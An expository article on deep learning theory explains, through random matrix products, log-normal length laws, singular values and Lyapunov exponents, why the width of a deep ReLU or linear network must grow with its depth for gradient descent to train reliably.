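# How wide a deep network must be for gradient descent to converge: random matrix products and depth

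## Depth, width and what a convergence guarantee says

A neural network is a function that maps an input vector to an output vector through a sequence of layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. Its depth is the number of layers that have weights, and its width is the number of neurons in each layer between the input and the output. Training almost always uses some form of gradient descent, which starts from random weights, measures the error on a set of examples, and repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that lowers the error fastest. The error depends on the weights in a complicated way, and in general gradient descent can stop at a poor solution or take impractically long. Wide layers make this less likely. How wide they must be in a deep network is largely a question about random matrices, because an untrained network is, with one complication, a long product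 of them.

Depth was a practical obstacle before theorists studied it. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, recall that the image-recognition network AlexNet had 5 convolutional layers in 2012 and that its successors VGG and GoogLeNet had 19 and 22 layers. Stacking more layers did not work, and reaching 152 layers required a new architecture, the residual network, which adds each block's input to its output.

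### The network and its starting weights

The plainest architecture is the fully connected network, in which every neuron of one layer feeds every neuron of the next. Write L for the depth and m for the width. The first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W₁ with m rows, the layers after it multiply by m × m matrices, and the last matrix, W_L, has one row for each coordinate of the output. Between layers comes a simple nonlinear step, the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces every negative coordinate by zero and leaves the others alone. With three layers the whole function is

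f(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁x)).

Most practical networks also add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's weighted sum. In the first layer, an extra input coordinate with a fixed value has the same effect, and the theory usually omits the biases in later layers.

The training data are n pairs of an input x and a target y. The squared loss is half the sum, over these pairs, of the squared distance between f(x) and y. At each step, gradient descent replaces every matrix W by W − η · (gradient of the loss with respect to W), where η is the learning rate. The networks in the convergence proofs are over-parameterised, meaning they have far more weights than are needed to fit the data. A single matrix between two hidden layers of width 1,000 already has a million weights. Weights that fit the data exactly exist for such a network, and the proofs must show that gradient descent finds them.

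Gaussian initialisation draws every starting weight independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. In a network of width m, the variance is 1/m without ReLU and 2/m with it, so that each layer preserves the expected squared length of its input. If a vector h of length ‖h‖ enters a layer whose weight matrix W has entries of variance σ², each of the m coordinates of Wh is normal with mean zero and variance σ²‖h‖². The expected squared length of Wh is therefore mσ²‖h‖², which equals ‖h‖² when σ² = 1/m. A ReLU then sets the negative coordinates to zero. This halves the expected squared length, because each coordinate's distribution is symmetric about zero, and doubling the variance restores it.

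He, Zhang and colleagues derived the doubled variance in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) as a correction to Xavier initialisation, an earlier rule for linear layers. In their experiments with 22-layer ReLU networks, both rules worked, though the corrected one began to reduce the error sooner. At 30 layers, training stalled completely with the uncorrected rule, but the network still trained with the corrected one.

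*Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Du and Hu, 2019) shows that, without ReLU and with a matching scale for the last layer, the squared length of a network's output, averaged over all random draws of the weights, exactly equals that of its input at any depth. This can hold even when nearly every draw gives an output that is far too short, and much of the theory of width concerns this gap between the average and a typical draw.

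### Output and gradients as matrix products

For a given input, a ReLU either passes a coordinate unchanged or sets it to zero. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix does the same thing, with a 1 on the diagonal for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Call these matrices D₁ and D₂. The three-layer network becomes

f(x) = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁x,

a plain product, except that the D matrices depend on x and on the weights. This dependence is the complication mentioned above.

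The gradient has the same form. Change W₂ by a small amount Δ. The vector entering the second layer is D₁W₁x, so the layer puts out an extra ΔD₁W₁x, and the remaining layers carry this to the output as W₃D₂ΔD₁W₁x. (A small enough change flips no neuron, unless one sits exactly at zero.) The loss changes, to first order, by the inner product of that vector with the error f(x) − y. For one training example, the gradient with respect to W₂ is therefore

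(W₃D₂)ᵀ (f(x) − y) (D₁W₁x)ᵀ,

where ᵀ denotes the transpose, and the full gradient adds this up over the n examples. It contains the product of the layers before, the product of the layers after, and the error between them. The only matrix missing is the layer's own. In a network of depth 100, the gradient for layer 50 contains the other 99 weight matrices.

If those products are tiny, the weights hardly move, and if they are enormous, each step overshoots. Practitioners call this the vanishing and exploding gradient problem. Kaiming He and colleagues analyzed a VGG model with ten convolutional layers whose initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01 in every layer. The gradient propagated back from the tenth of these layers to the second was about 17,000 times smaller than under their own initialization rule.

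The D matrices depend on the weights, which makes the product harder to treat as random, but at initialisation this difficulty mostly goes away. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) use the fact that flipping the sign of all the weights entering a neuron leaves their distribution unchanged but switches the neuron from on to off or back. Each neuron is therefore on with probability one half, whatever the sizes of the weights. They prove that, for one fixed input, the network's matrix of derivatives has the same distribution of stretching factors as a product whose D matrices are filled by independent coin flips. They also show that the squared length of a fixed vector after such a product is approximately log-normal. *On the Stability of the Jacobian Matrix in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses the same model, with entries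 of variance 2/m and coin-flip gates, and extends it from Gaussian entries to a broad class of other random ones. Once training begins, the weights depend on the data and the coin-flip model no longer holds exactly.

### Deep linear networks

Removing the ReLUs leaves a deep linear network, f(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x. It can fit data no better than a single matrix, since the product of the L matrices is also a matrix. Theorists study it because training it is hard in some of the same ways as training a nonlinear network. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found long plateaus followed by sudden drops in the error, as in simulations of nonlinear networks, and derived exact solutions for the training dynamics from certain starting weights.

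The loss is convex (bowl-shaped) as a function of the product matrix but not as a function of the separate factors. For example, with two scalar weights, the loss (w₁w₂ + 1)² is zero at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but equals 1 at their midpoint (0, 0), which is impossible for a convex function. The midpoint is a saddle, where the gradient is zero but the loss is lower at some nearby points. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, points out that gradient descent with small steps converges to this saddle from any two equal positive weights.

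Such a start is a special case that a random start avoids. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, survey what is known for the squared loss. It has infinitely many global minima and many saddles, but every local minimum is global. Gradient descent can still be slow, because with two or more hidden layers some of the saddles are flat to second order, and it can spend a long time near them. Shamir proved that for networks with one neuron per layer and a standard random start, the number of steps grows exponentially with depth, with probability very close to 1.

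Shamir's argument starts from the difference between an average and a typical draw. If a weight is normal with mean zero and variance 1, its mean square is 1, so the mean square of a product of 100 independent such weights is also 1. But each weight's mean absolute value is below 0.8, so the product's is below 0.8¹⁰⁰, about two ten-billionths. Nearly every draw gives a gradient near zero, and a few very rare, very large products keep the mean square at 1. So the absence of bad local minima does not show that gradient descent converges, and the case for wide layers has to come from analyzing the steps gradient descent takes.

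### The parts of a convergence theorem

A convergence theorem for gradient descent typically has four parts: a condition on the width, a range for the learning rate, a bound on the number of steps, and a probability. One example is Du and Hu's result for deep linear networks with Gaussian starting weights. Leaving out logarithmic factors and assuming a target of moderate size, the width must be at least a constant times L · r · κ³ · d, where L is the depth, r the rank of the input data, d the dimension of the output, and κ the condition number, which measures how unevenly the inputs cover their directions. The largest permitted learning rate is proportional to 1/L. Within that range, the gap between the loss and its minimum shrinks by at least a fixed factor at every step, and getting within ε of the minimum takes a number of steps proportional to κ · log(1/ε). These guarantees hold with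 a probability, over the random starting weights, that can be brought as close to 1 as desired with a small increase in width.

Researchers in optimisation call the third part linear convergence. The error falls exponentially, and "linear" refers to its logarithm, which falls along a straight line or faster. If each step removes a tenth of the remaining error, 22 steps cut the error to about a tenth of its starting value, and 44 steps cut it to about a hundredth. The number of steps in Du and Hu's theorem does not depend on depth, and the convergence rate matches that of ordinary linear regression.

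Such a theorem gives a width that is sufficient for training to work. It does not show that narrower networks fail, and the width is often larger than necessary because the proof is loose. For instance, the ReLU theorem of Allen-Zhu and colleagues requires a width polynomial in n and L, but they did not try to reduce the exponents, so a narrower network may also train well.

Showing that width is necessary requires a separate proof that narrower networks fail, and one exists for deep linear networks. In *Provable Benefit of Orthogonal Initialization in Optimizing Deep Linear Networks*, Hu, Xiao and Pennington (2020) consider networks of depth L in which every layer's width grows no faster than L^a, for some fixed a < 1. They prove that, from a Gaussian start, with probability at least 0.9, the loss stays between 0.4 and 0.6 times the squared norm of the targets for a number of steps exponential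 in a power of L. Together with Du and Hu's theorem, this shows that the required width grows nearly linearly with depth.

The word "necessary" needs two qualifications. First, failure here means taking exponentially long. Shamir also proves that, under mild conditions on the start, gradient descent on one-neuron layers converges after exponentially many steps. Second, the lower bound applies only to the Gaussian start. Hu and colleagues prove in the same paper that starting from random orthogonal matrices removes the required width's dependence on depth.

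The bound also depends on more than depth. Shamir ran gradient descent on products of 25 × 25 matrices, with depths from 2 to 8, and found signs of the same exponential slowdown in at least some cases, although these networks were wider than they were deep. This is consistent with Du and Hu's result. Both r and d are 25 in that experiment, so their condition requires a width of at least some constant times 625L, which is far more than 25.

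### Linear in the samples or linear in the depth

In this literature, "linear width" and "sub-linear width" mostly describe width relative to the number of training samples n, not the depth L. *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) has "linear widths" in its full title, meaning linear in n, and its proof for the standard random initialization treats depth as a constant. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) uses sub-linear layer widths to mean that about √n neurons can be enough, and it does not track how its constants change with L. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) proves linear convergence for a network with one layer of width n, but "linear" there describes the convergence rate. The subtitle of *Stronger Convergence Results for Deep Residual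 Networks* (2019) refers to width that "scales linearly with training data size".

A network can be narrow compared with the number of training samples but wide compared with its depth. For example, if a network of depth 100 and width 1,000 is trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, its width is a fiftieth of the number of samples but ten times its depth. None of these four results shows how to change the width when the depth doubles.

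Width is sub-linear in depth if the width m grows more slowly than the depth L. The term describes a family of networks, because a single network has no growth rate. If m = √L, for example, the width is 10 at depth 100 and 100 at depth 10,000, and the ratio L/m grows without limit.

### One hundred scalar weights

In a toy network with one weight per layer and no ReLU, small deviations of the weights from 1 compound with depth. With 100 layers, the weights multiply to about 0.00003 if each is 0.9 and to about 14,000 if each is 1.1.

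Suppose the input and the target are both 1 and the learning rate is 0.01. In the first network, the error is close to −1 and the product of the other 99 weights is again about 0.00003, so the first step changes each weight by about 0.0000003. In the second network, the error is about 14,000 and the product of the other 99 weights is about 12,500, so the first step moves every weight to about −1.7 million.

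A hundred weights of 0.99, by contrast, multiply to about 0.37, and a hundred of 1.01 to about 2.7, and gradient descent can work with either product. At this depth, then, it can tolerate a consistent error of one per cent per layer but not ten per cent. A random matrix of width m also multiplies the length of a given vector by a factor near 1, slightly above in some layers and slightly below in others. The factor tends to be closer to 1 in wider layers.

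## How the length of a vector changes through a random product

### Gaussian matrices without ReLU

In a deep linear network with Gaussian starting weights, multiplying a fixed vector of length 1 by an m × m weight matrix gives a vector whose m coordinates are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1/m, so its squared length is a sum of m squared standard normal variables, divided by m. The sum has a chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, written χ²ₘ, which has mean m and variance 2m. One layer therefore multiplies the squared length by a random factor distributed exactly as χ²ₘ/m, with mean 1 and variance 2/m.

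The second layer receives a random vector whose length is no longer 1. But the factor by which a Gaussian matrix stretches a vector has the same distribution whatever the vector's direction or length. So the second layer multiplies the squared length by another χ²ₘ/m, independent of the first. After L layers, as Hanin and Nica point out, the squared length has exactly the distribution of a product of L independent factors χ²ₘ/m. If the widths differ, each factor uses its own layer's width in place of m.

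Logarithms turn the product into a sum. Write one layer's factor as 1 + ε, where ε has mean 0 and variance 2/m. For small ε, log(1 + ε) is close to ε − ε²/2. On average the ε contributes nothing and the −ε²/2 contributes −1/m, so the logarithm drifts downwards by about 1/m per layer. Its variance is about that of ε, namely 2/m. (At m = 100 the exact drift is −0.01003, against an approximate −0.01.)

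Over L layers, the logarithm of the squared length has mean about −L/m and variance about 2L/m. It is a sum of many independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately normal. If β = 2L/m denotes the variance, called the log-variance, then the mean is about −β/2. A variable whose logarithm is normal is called log-normal, so the squared length is approximately log-normal.

### Why the average stays at 1 while the typical length falls

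The mean squared length is exactly 1 at every depth, as Du and Hu found. The typical value falls with depth because gains and losses of the same percentage do not cancel. A layer that increases the squared length by 10 per cent, followed by one that reduces it by 10 per cent, leaves 99 per cent of the original. These losses accumulate at the rate found above, 1/m per layer.

A log-normal variable with parameters −β/2 and β has median exp(−β/2) and mean 1, so the ratio of the mean to the median grows exponentially in β. At β = 5 the median is 0.08, and only 13 per cent of draws exceed the mean. Half of the mean comes from the 1.3 per cent of draws in which the squared length is above 12. Someone who averaged fifty random networks would have about an even chance of missing all such draws, and would then probably conclude that the mean was well below 1. Shamir's chains of scalar weights are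 the extreme case, with m = 1.

### The log-normal theorem

A ReLU switches off about half of the neurons in each layer at random, which adds to the fluctuations. Suppose the weights have variance 2/m and the input has length 1. Then m times a neuron's squared output is 2g² if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off, where g is a standard normal variable. This quantity has mean 1. Since g⁴ averages 3, its mean square is ½ × 4 × 3 = 6, so its variance is 5, compared with 2 for a linear neuron. Averaging over m neurons gives a variance of 5/m per layer, so β is about 5L/m for a ReLU network.

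The main theorem of Hanin and Nica covers both cases and many non-Gaussian weights. Each layer's matrix is DW/√(pn). W has independent entries with mean 0 and variance 1, n is the number of its columns, and D is a diagonal matrix of gates, each open (1) with probability p and closed (0) otherwise. The distribution of the entries must be symmetric about zero and have finite moments of every order, and no single value may have positive probability. Write n₀ for the input dimension, n₁, …, n_L for the widths of the layers, u for a fixed unit vector and M for the product. Then (n₀/n_L)‖Mu‖² is approximately log-normal with parameters −β/2 and β, where

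β = (3/p − 1) · (1/n₁ + … + 1/n_L) + (μ₄ − 3)/(p n₁) · (u₁⁴ + u₂⁴ + …)

and μ₄ is the mean fourth power of an entry of W.

The first coefficient is 2 when p = 1, which means there are no gates, and 5 when p = 1/2. The last term is zero for Gaussian entries (μ₄ = 3). It involves only the first layer because only the input can have its length concentrated in a few coordinates. The first multiplication spreads the length over the whole layer, so the corresponding terms for later layers are of order 1/n². For uniformly distributed weights, μ₄ is 1.8, and the term lowers β by at most 2.4/n₁ in a ReLU network. At a depth of 100 and equal widths, that is less than half a per cent of β. The details of the weight distribution therefore hardly matter, provided its variance is right.

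When p = 1/2, the gates are coin flips that model whether each neuron in a ReLU network is on or off, so the theorem applies to the network's Jacobian, its matrix of derivatives. It applies to one input at a time, because two inputs to the same network have related gates.

The origin of the number 3/p is clearest in Hanin and Nica's calculation of moments. Each entry of the product is a sum over paths through the network, with one neuron per layer. In the average of the k-th power of the squared length, symmetry cancels every term in which some weight appears an odd number of times, and the remaining terms behave like k paths that choose their neurons at random. A layer contributes a factor of 1 if the k paths pass through k different neurons. In a layer of width n, two of the paths meet at the same neuron with probability about k(k − 1)/(2n), and the layer then typically contributes 3/p.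 The scaling of the weights gives a factor of 1/p for each of the two paths, but both paths depend on the same gate, which is open with probability p, so the combined factor is 1/p. The 3 is the number of ways to pair the four strands that meet at the neuron.

On average, a layer contributes a factor of about 1 + (3/p − 1) · k(k − 1)/(2n). Multiplying over the layers gives exp(k(k − 1)β/2), which is the k-th moment of the log-normal variable. Other distributions have the same moments as the log-normal, so Hanin and Nica prove the statement about distributions separately. They subtract each layer's expected change from the logarithm, which leaves a martingale (a sequence whose steps average zero given the past), and then apply a central limit theorem for martingales.

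The approximation's exponent for the k-th moment is off by at most a constant times the sum of the squared reciprocal widths, provided k(k − 1)/2 is smaller than the smallest width. The largest gap between the exact and approximate cumulative distribution functions is at most a constant times the fifth root of the same sum, as long as β stays within a fixed range away from zero. If every layer has width m, the sum is L/m². Doubling both depth and width leaves β unchanged and halves L/m², but lowers the error bound for the distribution by only 13 per cent. The theorem also does not specify the constant, so it cannot be used to guarantee the approximation's accuracy for any particular network.

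Simulations suggest that the approximation is much better than this bound. Li, Nica and Roy (2021), in *The Future is Log-Gaussian*, extended the law to ReLU networks with residual connections, relying partly on a conjecture about how many neurons are on. When depth equaled width, the error in their predicted variance shrank in proportion to 1/m. In their simulations of networks of width 100, the infinite-width theory, in which the logarithm does not fluctuate, was already clearly wrong at a depth of 10.

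### A hundred ReLU layers

The table gives the squared length of a unit vector after 100 ReLU layers. The first two rows use the log-normal formula, and the third comes from a direct calculation.

| Width m | Log-variance β | Median squared length | Range of the middle two-thirds of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 1.6 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.08 | 0.009 to 0.8 |
| 20 | 31 | 0.000001 | 0.000000004 to 0.0003 |

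At width 1,000, a typical network changes the length only moderately. At width 100, an input of length 1 comes out with a median squared length of about 0.08, which is a length of about 0.29. Many draws give much shorter outputs, and the squared length commonly falls anywhere between about 0.01 and 0.75.

At width 20, L/m² is 0.25, and the theorem's error is no longer small. The direct calculation conditions on the number K of open gates in a layer, which is distributed like the number of heads in 20 fair coin flips. Given K, the layer multiplies the squared length by χ²_K/10. Averaging the logarithm over K, leaving out K = 0, gives a drift of −0.137 per layer and a variance of 0.312, while the formula gives −0.125 and 0.25. Over 100 layers, the difference in drift makes the true median about a third of the formula's 0.000004. The omitted case, in which every gate in some layer is closed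 and the output is exactly zero, has probability about one in ten thousand.

An independent formula agrees with this. In *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026) calculate the drift exactly for networks with leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative coordinates by a small slope instead of setting them to zero. For a slope of 0.01, their values for the drift of the squared length are −0.176 at width 16 and −0.082 at width 32, which lie on either side of −0.137.

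### Unequal widths

When the widths differ, β depends on the sum of their reciprocals, and a single narrow layer adds little to it. If one of the 100 layers of width 1,000 is narrowed to width 20, the sum rises from 0.1 to 0.149 and β from 0.5 to 0.75, so the median falls from 0.78 to 0.69. With ten layers of width 20, β is about 3 and the median is 0.23. If wide and narrow layers alternate, β is about 12.8, about half its value for a network of width 20 throughout. The wide layers add almost nothing to the sum, but they do not cancel the fluctuations from the narrow ones.

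For a fixed number of layers and neurons, equal widths are best, as Hanin (2018) shows in *Which Neural Net Architectures Give Rise to Exploding and Vanishing Gradients?* This is because the harmonic mean of a set of widths never exceeds their ordinary mean, and the two are equal only if all the widths are equal. A hundred layers of width 1,000 have 100,000 neurons and a β of 0.5. Fifty layers of width 1,900 and fifty of width 100 have the same total number of neurons, but a β of 2.6. Equal widths are also best for a fixed number of weights, as long as the widths do not vary too much.

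### Exploding and vanishing gradients

Gradients fluctuate in the same way. For one training example, the size of a middle layer's gradient is the length of the input carried forward to that layer times the length of the error carried back to it. Each length contributes variance from the layers it has passed through, so if the error is held fixed, the log of the gradient's squared size has variance close to β in every layer. When β is large, the gradients are therefore tiny in every layer in a typical draw and huge in a rare one.

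Hanin studies the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs in a ReLU network whose weights have the variance proposed by He and colleagues. The mean square of each derivative is exactly 1/n₀, whatever the depth and the widths. The mean fourth power is exponential in S, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths, and with Gaussian weights it lies between (2/n₀²) · exp(S/2) and (18/n₀²) · exp(18S). Although the two exponents are far apart, these bounds show that when deeper and deeper networks are built from an infinite list of widths, the fluctuations stay bounded if and only if the sum of all the reciprocals is finite. The sum is finite for widths 10, 40, 90, 160 and so on, which grow like the square of the layer's position, but not for widths 10, 20, 30, 40 and so on, even though it then grows only like the logarithm of the depth. If all the layers have the same width m,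 S is about L/m, so m must grow at least in proportion to L to keep the fluctuations bounded.

To examine whether adjusting the learning rate to an unlucky draw could rescue it, Hanin studies how much the squared derivatives differ from one another within a single network, and proves that their variance, averaged over draws, is also exponential in S. However, a few draws with enormous derivatives can dominate this average, as they dominate the mean squared length, so the result does not show that the derivatives in a typical network are unusually uneven.

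Hanin reports some experimental support for S, which predicted well how quickly deep networks began to train. He reproduces a figure from joint work with David Rolnick, in which fully connected ReLU networks of various shapes learned to classify the handwritten digits in MNIST. The figure shows how many passes through the data they needed, on average over 100 runs, to reach 20 per cent accuracy, where guessing gives about 10. The experiment concerns only the very start of training in fully connected networks, and the theorems assume independent weights, so neither covers convolutional or residual networks or an orthogonal start.

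The dependence on L/m also appears with activation functions other than ReLU. *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (Hanin, 2023) considers a class of smooth activation functions that includes the hyperbolic tangent, with the weight variance chosen so that signals neither grow nor decay at infinite width. To leading order in 1/m, the variance of the output's derivatives grows like L/m.

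### The order of the limits

Much of the theory of wide networks lets the width go to infinity at a fixed depth. Each factor χ²ₘ/m then tends to 1, and the logarithm of the squared length tends to 0. If instead the width is fixed and the depth goes to infinity, the logarithm tends to −∞. The 2018 text of Hanin and Nica gives this limit as +∞, but the sign must be negative. Each factor has mean 1 and is not constant, so the mean of its logarithm is below the logarithm of its mean, which is 0. Every layer therefore has a negative drift, and by the law of large numbers the drift eventually outweighs the fluctuations, which grow only like √L. *Fractional moment-preserving initialization schemes for training deep neural networks* (2020) contains a matching theorem that the outputs of networks without biases, under the initialisation of He and colleagues, converge to zero with probability 1.

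So the two limits do not commute, and neither describes a network whose depth and width are comparable. If L and m grow together with L/m tending to a constant c, the logarithm for a ReLU network has a normal limit with mean −5c/2 and variance 5c. Given the length of the last hidden vector, each output coordinate is normal, but that length is approximately log-normal, so the output has heavier tails than a normal distribution. *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks* (2021) derives this mixture and shows that the output becomes Gaussian if the depth grows like a power of the width with exponent below 1. Celli (2026), in *Wide neural networks with general weights*, bounds the distance from the Gaussian limit for a single input. For linear and ReLU networks with Gaussian weights and suitable variances, the bound is of order L/m. For general activation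 functions and weights, the result allows the depth to grow only like the cube root of the logarithm of the width.

Whether the width and depth limits commute depends on the architecture. According to *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026), the order of the limits does not matter in linear residual networks that multiply each layer's contribution by 1/√L, where L is the depth.

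Rescaling the weights can remove the drift but not the fluctuations, because multiplying every weight matrix by the same constant adds the same amount to the logarithm at each layer and leaves its variance unchanged. Kogler and colleagues choose the constant that makes the drift exactly zero, and prove for leaky ReLU networks of fixed width that the logarithm of the length is then approximately normal with mean zero and a standard deviation proportional to √L. (Their law of large numbers fails for plain ReLU, where a layer with every gate closed can reduce the signal to zero.) They trained networks of width 10 and depth 100 on MNIST, with 100 random seeds. Their scalings, with Gaussian or orthogonal weights, strongly outperformed the standard ones, and individual runs either failed to train at all or typically passed 85 per cent accuracy. With zero drift, the mean squared length is no longer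 1 but grows exponentially with L/m, so the correction stops outputs from typically being too short but makes enormous ones more likely. Whatever the scale, β can be made small in a plain Gaussian network only by making the layers wider.

### Several vectors at once

The log-normal law for one vector can be extended to the several inputs in a training set. *Geometric Dyson Brownian Motions and the Free Log-Normal Limit* (Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, 2026) studies k linearly independent inputs passing through the same deep linear network, in the limit where depth and width grow in proportion. The determinant of the k × k matrix of inner products between the vectors is the squared volume of the box they span. The change in the logarithm of this determinant is normally distributed, with mean −k(k + 1)/2 · L/m and variance 2k · L/m. For k = 1, these are the −L/m and 2L/m of the chi-squared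 calculation.

For larger k, the volume shrinks faster than the lengths alone would explain. For two perpendicular unit vectors at L/m = 1, the logarithm of each squared length averages −1, for a total of −2, but the logarithm of the squared area averages −3. The remaining −1 comes from the angle between the vectors, which typically shrinks from 90 degrees to about 37.

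## How a random product treats different directions

The log-normal law applies to a single vector chosen independently of the weights. A training set contains many vectors, and a network that roughly preserves the length of each can still send them all in almost the same direction. How evenly a matrix treats different directions depends on its singular values, s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … ≥ s_m, which are the half-lengths of the axes of the ellipsoid it makes from the unit sphere. The largest and smallest factors by which the matrix stretches any vector are s₁ and s_m. A matrix is well conditioned if the ratio s₁/s_m is not large, so that it stretches all directions about equally.

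For a fixed unit vector u and a product M, the squared length of Mu is a weighted average of M's squared singular values. The weights are the squared components of u along M's right singular vectors, and in a Gaussian product each weight averages 1/m. The squared length of Mu therefore reflects the mean of the squared singular values, which can be close to 1 even if most of them are nearly zero and a few are large.

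A product of L Gaussian layers of width m nearly preserves the length of one fixed vector if m is well above L. If m is well above kL, the product is a near-isometry on a k-dimensional subspace, meaning that it changes the length of every vector in the subspace by at most a small constant factor. But a square Gaussian product is badly conditioned as a full matrix, however wide it is.

### Near-isometry on a subspace

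Du and Hu use a covering argument to extend a bound for one vector to a whole k-dimensional subspace. They first show that, when m exceeds a constant times L, the product preserves the length of a fixed vector to within 10 per cent, except with a probability that falls exponentially in m/L. They then choose at most 300ᵏ points on the subspace's unit sphere so that every unit vector in the subspace lies within 0.01 of one of them. The probability that the product changes the length of at least one of these points by more than 10 per cent is at most 300ᵏ times the probability for a single point. This bound is still small if m/L is a large enough multiple of k.

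The vectors between the points still need a bound. Let s be the largest factor by which the product stretches any unit vector in the subspace. Each such vector differs from its nearest point by a vector of length at most 0.01, and the product stretches this difference to a length of at most 0.01s. So s is at most 1.1 + 0.01s, which gives s ≤ 1.12. The same comparison bounds the smallest stretch from below, and Du and Hu state the result with the rounder limits 0.8 and 1.2. They apply it to the product of the early layers on the span of the inputs, and to the transposed product of the late layers on the output space.

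The constants are large. Under the log-normal approximation, a deviation of 10 per cent has a probability of roughly exp(−0.009 m/L), while 300ᵏ is exp(5.7k), so the argument needs a width of more than 600kL. The scaling with kL is still right. By the volume law of Li, de Dios Pont and colleagues, the product lowers the logarithm of the squared volume spanned by k perpendicular unit vectors by an average of (k + 1)L/(2m) per direction. For k = 20 and L = 100, the directions shrink to a geometric mean of 0.59 of their original length at width 1,000 and 0.995 at width 100,000.

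### The full square matrix

A product between two hidden layers acts on all m directions, so k equals m, and the width m can't be well above kL. Even a single m × m Gaussian matrix is badly conditioned. Its largest singular value is close to 2 and its smallest is of order 1/m, so at width 1,000 they typically differ by a factor of several thousand.

Depth makes this much worse, as the determinant shows. The absolute value of the determinant is the factor by which a matrix multiplies volume, and it equals the product of the singular values. It also equals the product of the lengths of the parts of each column perpendicular to the earlier columns. In one layer's matrix, that part of the j-th column has m − j + 1 free coordinates, so its squared length has the distribution of χ² with m − j + 1 degrees of freedom, divided by m, and is about (m − j + 1)/m. The logarithm of that fraction, averaged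 over the columns, is about −1. Each layer therefore multiplies the geometric mean of the squared singular values by about 1/e, and making the layers wider does not change this. After 100 layers the geometric mean of the singular values is about e⁻⁵⁰, or 2 × 10⁻²², while the mean of their squares still has expected value 1.

A small share of the directions must then account for nearly all of the length. One can estimate their number as (Σs²)²/Σs⁴, which equals the rank if all the non-zero singular values are the same. At infinite width the mean of s⁴ is L + 1, so the estimate is m/(L + 1). A product of 100 layers of width 10,000 therefore behaves like a matrix with about 100 significant directions. This also explains the condition on subspaces, since a subspace keeps its shape only if its dimension is far below m/L.

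### The largest singular value

Du and Hu also bound s₁ for the square products in the middle of the network. Covering the whole m-dimensional sphere would take too many points, so they divide the coordinates into blocks of a small constant times m/L each and apply the covering argument within each block. A general vector is a sum of pieces from roughly L blocks, and adding up the pieces introduces a factor of √L, so their bound on s₁ is a constant times √L.

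This is the true order when the width goes to infinity first. Akemann, Burda and Kieburg (2018), in *From Integrable to Chaotic Systems*, put the upper edge of the squared singular values, after normalisation, at

(L + 1)^(L + 1) / L^L,

which is close to eL for large L. They use complex Gaussian matrices, but real ones have the same edge in this limit. The expression comes from the Fuss–Catalan numbers, which are the averages of the successive powers of s² at infinite width. For L = 1 they are the Catalan numbers 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on. Each is a growing multiple of the one before, and the multiple tends to 4. High powers of s² are dominated by its largest value, so the largest s² is 4 and s₁ is 2. For general L the multiple tends to the expression above. At depths of 10 and 100, s₁ is about 5.3 and 16.5, although a fixed vector keeps its length almost exactly.

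With coin-flip ReLU gates, the same method gives about 2eL for the largest s², or a stretch of about 23 at depth 100. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (2026) proves that the largest squared singular value of a ReLU network's Jacobian converges to the edge of the limiting distribution. With bounded activation functions, which do not include ReLU, each neuron's slope replaces its gate. Pastur's *On Random Matrices Arising in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proves that, for Gaussian weights, the slopes' dependence on the weights does not affect the limiting distribution of singular values at fixed depth.

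These limits keep the depth fixed. According to the overview in *Top Singular Value in Sum-Products of Random Matrices* (Huang and Hanin, 2026), if L and m grow in proportion, s₁ for complex Gaussian matrices is √m times a factor that depends only on L/m. This is consistent with √(eL) when L/m is small, because √(eL) = √m · √(eL/m). Huang and Hanin know of no comparably precise result for real Gaussian matrices, the kind used in neural networks.

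### Lyapunov exponents

The opposite limit keeps the width fixed and lets the depth grow. Each singular value then grows or shrinks exponentially with L, and its rate is the Lyapunov exponent

γ_k = limit of (1/L) log s_k.

Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced such rates in 1892 to study the stability of differential equations, as Liu, Wang and Wang (2018), in *Lyapunov exponent, universality and phase transition for products of random matrices*, recount. Furstenberg and Kesten proved in 1960 that, for independent random matrices under mild conditions, the rate of the largest singular value converges with probability 1 to a constant. Oseledets later proved this for all of them. The constants are usually hard to calculate, but Charles Newman found them for Gaussian matrices. Hanin and Paouris (2020), in *Non-asymptotic Results for Singular Values of Gaussian Matrix Products*, give the formula as

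γ_k = ½ [log(2/m) + ψ((m − k + 1)/2)],

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large x, ψ(x) is close to log x − 1/(2x).

The formula follows from an idea of Furstenberg and Kesten, that the largest stretch and the stretch of a fixed vector have the same exponential rate. A fixed vector typically has a component of about 1/√m along the most favourable direction, so its stretch is smaller than the largest by a factor of about √m. This factor does not grow with depth, so it does not affect the rate. γ₁ is therefore the average change per layer in the logarithm of a fixed vector's length, which is ½ E[log(χ²ₘ/m)], or about −1/(2m).

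The same reasoning applied to areas gives the second exponent. The product s₁s₂ is the largest factor by which M multiplies the area of a parallelogram, and the area of a fixed parallelogram has the same rate as s₁s₂. Each layer multiplies the squared area by two independent factors, χ²ₘ/m for the first side and χ²ₘ₋₁/m for the part of the second side perpendicular to the first. Subtracting the rate for length leaves γ₂ = ½ E[log(χ²ₘ₋₁/m)]. Applying the same argument to volumes in higher dimensions gives the remaining exponents.

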